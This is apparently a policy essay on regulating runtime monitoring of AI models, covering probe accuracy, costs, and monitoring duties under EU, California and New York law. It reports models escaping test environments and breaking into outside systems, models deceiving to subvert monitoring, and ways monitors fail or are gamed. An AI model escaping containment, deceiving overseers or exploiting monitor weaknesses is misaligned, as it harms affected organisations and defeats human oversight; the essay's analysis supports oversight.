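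A probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of deceptive cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. Zhang and colleagues call the probe experiment preliminary. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, as it processed the agents' transcripts, not the activations of the agents that had lied. The experiment therefore tests whether one model's activations can reveal a lie in another model's transcript, which is close to what a text monitor does, and leaves open whether a lying model's own activations would reveal the lie.

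Companies do examine the activations of their newest models for unwanted behaviour, but the clearest recent example took place before release. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written explanations while auditing Claude Opus 4.6, and traced the model's unprompted replies in Russian to badly formed training data. Such an audit can take days and needs no threshold, so it provides little evidence about error rates in live use.

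OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new model, built to work for long periods, after incidents of unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It then added monitoring that assesses what a whole sequence of actions is working toward. This supports monitoring a model's own conduct, but it doesn't show that probes are accurate enough to do it. Alfano and colleagues likewise leave open whether their cyber-misuse probe would work on a model that was trying to avoid detection.

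A regulator could now set error rates for detecting certain kinds of misuse, using published results as a guide. For deception, the evidence supports at most a duty to test monitors and report the results, because any fixed detection rate would be a guess.

### What an accuracy standard must specify

An accuracy standard for misuse must specify at least five things. A clause for the example service might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

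| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Harm | Requests for practical help in breaking into a computer system without permission, with written guidance on borderline cases |
| Test data | Exchanges that the company did not use to train the monitor or choose its threshold |
| Error rates | At least 90% of harmful exchanges caught and at most 0.05% of harmless ones flagged |
| Conditions | The whole monitoring system, at the threshold in use, with separate results for long prompts, long conversations and specialist users |
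| Retesting | Before any change to the model, monitor or threshold goes live |

A vague definition of the harm limits how accurate any monitor can be. In the high-stakes study, human annotators agreed only 77.6% of the time, and a monitor cannot be 90% accurate about something people agree on less than 90% of the time. Requests for help with a specific weapon are easier to define than "high-stakes" or "harmful" conversations, so a regulator would do better to start with narrow categories.

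The choice of test data can change a monitor's measured accuracy as much as the choice of monitor. At one fixed threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in their main test, many of which resembled attacks, but only 0.56% of the ordinary coding sessions described earlier. On a public set of single cybersecurity requests, it flagged 78.7% of the harmful ones and 5.7% of the harmless ones. A company allowed to choose among these accurate figures would naturally publish the 0.56%.

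A company can also make its monitor look more accurate by choosing it after seeing the test results. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. For one type, that version had a weighted error of 4.5% on the test data. If they had instead picked the version that did best on the test data, they could have reported 2.2%. The final test therefore has to use data that the company has not seen, whoever runs it.

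The test also has to be large enough to show that wrong flags are rare. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of those 3,217 coding sessions, but they calculate that its true rate could still be as high as 0.12%. At 10 million sessions a day, that would be 12,000 wrong flags daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a company would need about 6,000 harmless exchanges without a single wrong flag. Harmful exchanges are harder to collect than harmless ones. In the base-rate example, the monitor misses ten harmful exchanges among nearly 10 million that it lets through, and nobody will find those by checking a sample. The detection rate therefore has to be measured on examples that experts write or collect, and its accuracy depends on how realistic those examples are.

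A standard needs limits on both kinds of error, because a company can always reduce one by allowing more of the other. Kramár and colleagues initially gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they used in the end. With the lower weight, the selected design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weight, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks, compared with 8.6%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues that a good probe score is not enough and that evaluations should test a decision rule fixed in advance. For a regulator, that means testing the threshold the company actually uses and ignoring AUROC.

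The conditions include whether false alarms are counted per message or per conversation. An agent's session may contain hundreds of messages, and one false alarm can interrupt all of its work. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by the share of conversations flagged. If each message had an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, a session of 200 messages would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that set a 0.05% limit without specifying the unit could allow false alarms in either 0.05% or nearly 10% of such sessions.

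Retesting matters because a model update can change a probe's error rates even when the probe itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the underlying open-weight model with a later version and measured again. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons on one group of updates, most of which turned a basic text predictor into a chat assistant. In nine further comparisons, mostly between successive versions of chat assistants, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

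In the worst case the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean 1.5 million wrong flags a day for the example service. In the case where the rate fell, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%. A company could easily overlook this second failure because it would notice only fewer complaints.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these cases. It measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even as many harmless prompts cross the threshold. The earlier finding that probes can transfer unchanged from a base model to its successors rests on the same kind of measure, so a probe's threshold may not transfer with it.

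False alarms are simple to fix by resetting the monitor's threshold using stored harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim did this, the false positive rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. The reset needs no new labelling, so a regulator could require it after every update without adding much work. To measure how many harmful prompts the monitor now misses, the company has to keep a labelled set of harmful prompts and run it through each new model.

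## Finding the monitoring duties already in law

The main AI laws of the EU, California and New York contain nothing like that accuracy clause. Most require companies to reduce a risk or report a harm, but let them choose the method. Laws on companion chatbots come closest to requiring runtime monitoring, but they apply to a narrow group of services and one kind of statement.

### Three provisions of the AI Act

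The AI Act's strictest rules for language models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. Article 55 requires providers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from how people use the model. The article doesn't contain the word "monitor". A provider could argue that it mitigates the risk of people requesting help with weapons by training the model to refuse, and the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules, would have to show that this was not enough.

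The same article requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay," relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. A company can track only the incidents it hears about, so it needs some source of information to meet this duty, which could be a probe but could also be customers' emails.

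Articles 72 and 26(5) require monitoring only of high-risk AI systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. If the company behind the homework tutor added a tool for grading exams, it would need a system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the tool's performance throughout its life. The school, as deployer, would have to "monitor the operation" of the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the school had reason to think the tool presented a risk, it would have to stop using the tool and inform the company and the authorities.

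This is monitoring in the product-safety sense, as when a carmaker collects reports of faulty brakes. The tutor company might comply by comparing a monthly sample of the tool's grades with teachers' grades and investigating complaints. Neither article requires anyone to check each exchange or to stop a bad answer before it reaches the user. Under these articles, the company has to find out whether the grades are accurate and fair, which a probe for weapons requests would not measure.

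Neither article applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
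| Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Collect and analyse data on performance | December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Monitor operation according to the instructions | Same as Article 72 |

These provisions leave much uncovered. A company that builds a general-purpose chatbot on someone else's model has no duty to monitor it under any of the three, unless the chatbot has a high-risk use. The same goes for a host that only rents out computing for an open-weight model.

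### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55, although doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter in working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

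Under Measure 3.5, signatories carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring" to learn whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not adopt. Most gather information from outside the service, for instance through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, or searches of public forums and known malware. One involves privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs. The last is monitoring "aspects of models" relevant to systemic risk that "are not transparent to third parties". The measure's example is a hidden chain of thought, the reasoning some models write before answering that the company doesn't show to users.

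The activations of a model like Claude or Gemini fit that description well, since nobody outside the company can see them. An official at the AI Office could therefore cite this item when asking a provider whether it had considered probes. But a provider that had considered them and chosen other methods would have met the requirement. A provider could also comply without blocking anything, because the measure is about gathering information. If the example service ran a probe in shadow mode on 1% of its traffic, it would score 100,000 exchanges a day and learn a good deal about how people misuse the model, but it wouldn't stop any harmful answers.

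Blocking falls under Measure 5.1, which requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". "Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" is the second of eight examples. Others include training the model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users, and a signatory could in principle rely on those without running a monitor. A probe reads activations, which are neither inputs nor outputs, so the second example doesn't literally cover it, but it would fit under the last example, "other emerging safety mitigations".

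So none of these monitoring provisions names activations, and it is broadly true that they set an aim and leave the technique open. The mention of hidden chains of thought is a partial exception. It suggests that the drafters were willing to point to a particular internal signal when they thought it important, and a later version could add activations to the same line. (The terms on which outside evaluators get access to a model are a separate matter.)

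Leaving the technique open lets a company that can't read activations comply by monitoring text. The drawback for the regulator is that a company that can read activations is also free to ignore them.

The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, narrow that freedom somewhat. Signatories recognise in them that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", and that a provider's method merits "consideration for wider adoption" if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. Now that Google and OpenAI run probes on some of their models, another signatory would find it harder to defend a service with no runtime monitor, even though the Code's text hasn't changed.

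A signatory that does use a probe has to disclose it under Measure 7.3, which requires signatories to describe all their safety mitigations to the AI Office, explain how they meet Measure 5.1 and state their limitations. Measure 1.3 also requires a signatory to reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined, for example because mitigations have become much less effective. In Shire and Kim's experiment, a model update halved a probe's detection rate. A drop like that might trigger a reassessment, but only if the company had measured it.

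### The Hugging Face incident and the first enforcement steps

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers just after an incident that made monitoring a political issue. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and notified the AI Office. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google disclosed in September. During a test, a Gemini model guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise and entered the systems of three real companies.

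None of these incidents began with a customer's prompt, so even a perfectly accurate probe would have missed them all if it screened only customers' exchanges. A rule meant to prevent such incidents would have to cover a company's internal tests as well as its public service, and require monitoring of the model's own conduct, where the evidence on probes is weakest.

On July 31, senior Commission officials said AI developers should have tools in place to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission's powers took effect two days later. It first used them in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the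 commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how the companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

A company is legally required to answer the Commission's request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, ask a company to take specific measures, and fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

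In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

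The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has asked companies several times how they monitor their models, but has not yet penalised one for monitoring them badly. To do so, it would have to argue that poor monitoring amounted to a failure to assess and mitigate systemic risk, because Article 55 contains no separate monitoring duty.

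### Incidents that may escape the reporting duty

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report future ones. The full title ends with "If We're Lucky", and the Act's definition of a serious incident makes the duty to report depend partly on luck.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Whether an incident counts as serious therefore depends on its outcome. If two AI agents escape from identical tests and attack two companies with the same methods, one might destroy a customer database while a well-configured firewall stops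 the other. The first incident is probably reportable and the second probably isn't, although both show the same failure of containment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, which makes the threshold hard to apply even when harm occurs.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to clarify the terms, but it deals with a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. It describes that duty as meant to provide early warning. A definition that is met only after serious harm has occurred serves this purpose poorly.

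A company could also avoid the Act's duties through its exclusion for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all happened during tests. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't apply to an escape.

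There is a reasonable argument that the Act does apply before a model is released. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company may also be using a model internally for ordinary work while still testing it, which arguably brings the model within the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends to such research, and no court has settled the question.

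OpenAI's reporting shows that the definition of a "serious" incident leaves much room for interpretation. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. It had filed no formal incident report with the AI Office about RubyGems, or about a German-language website that its agents had turned into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly.

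GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Monitors would then matter much more, since a near miss often leaves no victim to complain and the company may be the only one able to notice it. But the law would need to define a near miss carefully, because counting every flag a monitor raises would overwhelm regulators with mistaken reports. A workable definition would cover something like a confirmed escape from a test environment, even if it did no damage.

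### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Like Article 55, the law lets developers choose their safeguards.

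However, SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This can make a voluntary commitment to monitoring enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to running probes on all traffic to its strongest model, switching them off to save money would break the law. The developer could first revise the framework, but would have to publish the new version and justify any material change. A developer can avoid being bound to specific monitoring by promising only "appropriate safeguards", so the law gives careful companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

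SB 53 mentions monitoring in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovery. One such incident is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The clause presupposes controls or monitoring for a model to subvert, but the law doesn't require a particular monitor.

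The other kinds of incident all involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars falls well short of that threshold. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold, so it required no notification there, though it led to one in Brussels.

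New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start only when someone at the company recognises the incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that go unnoticed.

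Reporting duties of this kind can discourage monitoring. A developer with a good monitor will discover and have to report more incidents, attracting questions from regulators and journalists, while a developer that looks less carefully will have a cleaner record. When monitoring was expensive, a company could plausibly cite the cost as its reason for not looking. That excuse is weaker now that monitoring takes about 1% of computing, but neither state's law makes failing to look for incidents a violation in itself.

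### Companion chatbots and suicidal statements

Lawmakers have gone further with companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance with the user over many conversations. They acted after several families said that chatbots had contributed to their teenage children's suicides. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires anyone offering an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts at "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" by users. The protocol must include referring those users to a crisis service.

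California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires an operator, as enacted, to maintain "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a referral to a crisis line "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". An operator can't make that referral without detecting the statement, so the law implies a duty to detect. Since a user could make such a statement at any time, the operator needs some way to check every message.

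The chatbot itself could recognise a suicidal statement and give the number of a crisis line, without a separate monitor, if its developer had trained it to do so or the operator had instructed it to. But from July 1, 2027, California operators must report each year how many referrals they issued and what protocols they use to detect suicidal ideation. Referrals are easier to count when a classifier triggers a standard notice than when the chatbot mentions a crisis line in its own words. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase that the law doesn't define. An operator would have a good case that a probe or text classifier tested against clinicians' labels meets this requirement.

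These duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. Many operators are downstream deployers that use another company's model through an API, and they could not obey a duty to use probes. The API providers could, but they are not the operators. The laws do not specify a technique, so an operator can comply by using a text classifier or a well-instructed model.

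Detection is also easier to require here because a false alarm does little harm. Suppose that the example service is a companion chatbot and that 0.05% of its exchanges, or 5,000 a day, contain signs of suicidal thoughts, about the rate that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages in October 2025. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10% would correctly flag 4,500 of them and wrongly flag 9,995 others. About two-thirds of the referrals would go to people who had shown no such signs. That would be unacceptable if each flag sent police to someone's home, but receiving an unneeded phone number is only a minor annoyance.

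The 500 missed exchanges are more serious, and the two states' laws treat them differently. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts, so an imperfect monitor can be lawful. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day from operators that break the law. California lets a person injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it is unclear whether a single missed statement is a violation if the operator had a sound protocol. An error rate set in advance, like those discussed for misuse monitors, would settle that question.

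The annual count of referrals doesn't measure how well an operator's monitor detects suicidal statements. If one operator's monitor misses half of them and another's misses a tenth, the operator with the worse monitor will report fewer referrals from the same number of users in distress, and its service may look safer.

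## Deciding what a lower cost allows a regulator to require

Most of these laws require companies to take "appropriate" measures or make "reasonable" efforts, and the cost of a precaution helps determine whether it falls under those terms. Requiring a monitor that adds 23.7% to a company's computing bill may be unreasonable, but a company could hardly object to the expense of one that adds 1%. Courts have also rejected compulsory scanning for reasons unrelated to cost, and making monitoring cheaper doesn't resolve those objections.

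### Where the law takes cost into account

| Legal test | Who applies it | How cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Courts reviewing a law or an order | The burden must not be excessive for what the measure achieves |
| "State of the art" duty | Regulators and courts | Companies must keep up as better tools become available |
| Best available technology | Mostly environmental regulators | A technique is "available" only if the industry can afford it |
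| Negligence | Courts, after harm has occurred | Omitting a cheap precaution against serious harm is careless |

In EU law, a measure is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no less restrictive measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive. A cheap monitor reduces the burden on the company, but the burden on users depends on what the monitor reads and how often it is wrong.

A "state of the art" duty can become stricter without anyone amending it. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, gives an example from German copyright law, which lets website owners opt out of data mining in a "machine readable" way. In a case about photographs, a Hamburg court took the view that an opt-out written in ordinary prose could count, because language models can now understand such text. The remark didn't decide the case, which the defendant won on other grounds, but it shows how new technology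 can widen an existing duty. The Code of Practice's state-of-the-art wording could come to cover probes in the same way.

Environmental regulators have the most practice at tying legal standards to technology. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive bases factories' emission limits on the best available techniques, and officials periodically review what qualifies in each industry. Limits can tighten as cleaner equipment becomes affordable. An AI regulator could review monitors the same way, but would have to do it much more often.

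### Precautions that an industry has ignored

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews in time to take shelter, as several other tows did, but the only radios on board were the crew's own, and they weren't working. The tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios, which was normal, since only one company on that coast did.

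The appeal court held the tugs liable anyway. In its opinion, which Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, the court accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever most people in a trade do, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A suitable radio cost little, worked reliably if maintained and clearly protected the barges. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and the court said they were right and the others were "too slack".

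Suppose an API provider runs no monitor, and its model helps someone break into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could argue that the provider was careless, because Google already uses probes against this kind of misuse and Anthropic says its own probe-based monitor adds about 1% to computing costs. The provider could not defend itself just by pointing to competitors that also run no monitor.

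The hospital would still have to show that a monitor would probably have prevented the break-in, just as working radios would have received the weather reports. It could plausibly show this for a monitor that catches 90% of such requests, but much less easily for one that catches 43%, the rate McKenzie and colleagues measured for their best high-stakes probe at a strict threshold. Failing to use a low-cost monitor is therefore not enough to establish negligence if the monitor is inaccurate.

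*The T.J. Hooper* is about liability after a loss, and a regulator writing rules in advance doesn't need a court to find the industry careless. But regulators can use the case to answer a common objection to new rules, that few companies yet do what the rules would require.

### Weighing the monitor against the harm

Fifteen years later, Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, expressed the idea as a formula. The case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), concerned the *Anna C*, a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate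 precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that someone should have been on board during working hours in such a busy harbour. The barge's owner could therefore recover only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking.

To apply the formula to monitoring, suppose that the example service spends $100 million a year on computing, or about 2.7 cents per exchange, and that monitoring prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, for instance by removing a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. At a flag rate of 0.05%, human review takes 52 shifts a day at $400 each, or about $7.6 million a year. The results below assume that every monitor prevents the same harm.

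| Monitor | Yearly cost | Less than $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation text classifiers (23.7%) | $23.7 million | No |
| Small text classifier, then the full one (8.7%) | $8.7 million | Yes |
| The same, with human review | $16.3 million | No |
| Probe, then a text classifier (1%) | $1 million | Yes |
| The same, with human review | $8.6 million | Yes, narrowly |

The fall in price matters mainly because nobody knows P, and a cheaper monitor lets a regulator act on weaker evidence of danger. To justify requiring the first-generation classifiers, a regulator would have to show that monitoring removes at least a one-in-420 yearly chance of the disaster. To justify requiring the probe without reviewers, it would have to show a reduction of only one in 10,000.

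The probe with reviewers has much less room for error. If monitoring removes only a one-in-2,000 chance, the expected benefit halves to $5 million and the system fails the test. It also fails if each of the roughly 1.46 million wrong flags a year costs a user more than about 96 cents in lost time and trouble, because the total cost then exceeds the $10 million benefit.

A monitoring system can be worth its cost overall even if one part of it is not. Suppose automatic blocking alone averts $8 million of harm and human review raises that to $10 million. The reviewers cost $7.6 million but avert only another $2 million of harm. On these figures, a regulator should require the probe but not human review of every flag, unless the flags lead to something more serious than a blocked answer.

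### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

A legislature can also put a cost test in a statute to determine when the rest of the law takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, call this an automatability trigger. The regulation applies only once software can do most of the work of complying, at a set price and accuracy. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a bargain in which those who want more regulation agree to wait and those who want less commit to regulating later.

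Their example is a bill to fine anyone who exports certain dangerous models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. At present, finding out whether a model meets this description takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company may be unable to afford. Under the specimen clause, the bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists that

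- can tell whether the bill covers a given model;
- has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1% each;
- is available to all affected companies on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model; and
- summarises its analysis clearly enough for a person to check.

The numbers are placeholders, but a 1% false-alarm rate is a sensible limit for a test that a company runs once per model. A company that tests ten harmless models a year would expect one false alarm a decade. On the example service, the same rate would produce about 100,000 false flags a day. Reviewing them would take 1,042 shifts a day and cost about $152 million a year, 1.5 times what the service spends on computing.

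A trigger for monitoring needs a much lower false positive rate and a price limit that grows with the service. It might look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system catches at least 90% of harmful exchanges and flags at most 0.05% of harmless ones, or 1% for specialist users, on test data that the regulator holds |
| Price | The total cost, including review, testing and staff, is at most 10% of what a service spends on computing |
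| Availability | At least two unrelated suppliers offer a system that works with the access this type of service has |
| Decision | The regulator tests candidates every year and publishes its findings, and a court can review a refusal |
| Suspension | The duty lapses for a type of service if no system still qualifies |

The monitor described above, which costs $8.6 million with full review, would meet the price limit, but the accuracy limit would be harder to meet. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, far above the 1% allowed for specialists. A service with 10,000 exchanges a day would probably exceed the price limit, because it spends only about $100,000 a year on computing and one red-teaming programme costs $95,000. The duty would not apply to such services until suppliers found a way to share the cost of testing.

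The line about decisions addresses a flaw that O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026). Their sample text doesn't require the Secretary to decide, so an administration that dislikes regulation could postpone the law indefinitely. Requiring two suppliers would keep one company from charging whatever it likes. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a similar safeguard for a related proposal, under which regulators would favour companies that use an approved compliance tool.

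A trigger can also take effect too late, if a danger arrives before the tool that makes regulating it cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous, at least for risks that grow with general ability. This reply is less convincing for monitoring. Probes cost little to run because they reuse a model's activations, and a very capable model could still be hard to monitor accurately. No probe has been shown to reliably detect a model's own deception in live use, so a trigger for that harm would stay off until one was, however capable models became. The law could set a deadline, after which providers without a qualifying monitor would have to take another precaution, such as limiting the riskiest capabilities to vetted users.

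Providers would also have some control over when the trigger took effect. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to create a market for compliance tools, since suppliers would know they would have customers. But a supplier can't build a probe for a closed model without access to its activations. A provider that wanted to delay the duty could refuse that access and do little work on its own probes.

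### Will compliance become almost free?

Ohm makes the stronger claim that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He argues that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, much of which language models can already do. He finds that the AI Act's duties largely consist of gathering information, summarising it and writing documents. If he is right, critics will still be able to object that a rule is useless or badly aimed, but not that it is too expensive to comply with.

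However, Ohm's definition of a compliance burden leaves out most of what monitoring costs. It covers paperwork and the judgement that goes into it, but not the changes a law requires in a company's products or conduct, which include running a monitor and blocking answers. Of the costs in the earlier calculations, his argument applies most clearly to documentation, such as writing up test results and reporting them to a regulator.

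Ohm also grants that some work will be hard to automate, such as consulting the public or having a board examine a decision. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. They mention human red-teaming, and waiting periods that better software can't shorten. Companies also lose what they could have earned by using the same staff and computers for something else.

Software might soon do most of the flag review, which would remove much of the $7.6 million. But if a law requires a human decision before a company suspends an account or reports a user, the cost stays by the legislature's choice. Ohm's argument can still help someone drafting such a rule separate costs that a company can expect to shrink from costs that the law itself creates.

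Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, reach a related conclusion by starting from how hard compliance is. They cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and argue that even unlimited human effort would be too slow, because a system may change again as soon as an assessor has finished checking it. Resetting a probe's threshold after every model update is an example of work that only software can do often enough. But Marino and Lane set out goals for software that mostly doesn't exist yet, so their paper supports the direction of Ohm's forecast more than its size.

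### Naming a technique or setting a result

A regulator who decides that monitoring is worth its cost can require a technique ("run a probe on every exchange") or a result ("catch at least 90% of requests for help with biological weapons"). If the rule names a technique, companies know what they must do and inspectors know what to look for. Small companies also don't have to prove how accurate their monitors are. But a company could comply by running a useless probe, and a deployer that uses a model through an API can't run one.

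A rule that names a technique can also keep companies using it after a better one exists. Suppose a regulator had read Anthropic's first study in early 2025 and required separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A year later, Anthropic had a system that added about 1% to computing costs instead of 23.7%. Under that rule, the example service would still have to pay $23.7 million a year for the old design, even if it also ran the new one. Companies would also have had little reason to develop the new system, since using it alone would have been illegal. A rule that requires probes today could likewise discourage companies from developing a replacement.

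A rule that sets a required result lets companies look for the cheapest method that works, which is why O'Keefe and Frazier describe such rules as a traditional way to reduce the cost of regulation. Results can be hard to measure, though. A company can tune its monitor to the official test, which may leave out the attacks that matter most. Success is also harder to measure for rare disasters than for factory smoke, because years can pass without a disaster whether or not the monitor works.

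AI regulators could borrow a compromise from emission rules. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, permits generally set limits that the best available techniques can meet, without telling the factory which technique to use. An AI regulator could likewise set error rates that the best available monitors can meet, and publish a list of monitors presumed to meet them. A small host could install a listed monitor and avoid most of the testing, while a large provider could use something better if it proved that its choice met the error rates. The presumption should be rebuttable, so that a company can't keep relying on a listed monitor that clearly fails in practice. The list would also need an expiry date, because attackers would study the monitors on it.

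### Objections that a lower price does not answer

The leading European judgment on compulsory filtering relied only partly on cost. SABAM, a Belgian society that represents composers and other authors, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing music illegally. A Brussels court appointed an expert, who reported that filtering faced many technical obstacles but might be possible, and the court then ordered Scarlet to block the files. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU's highest court whether EU law allowed such an order.

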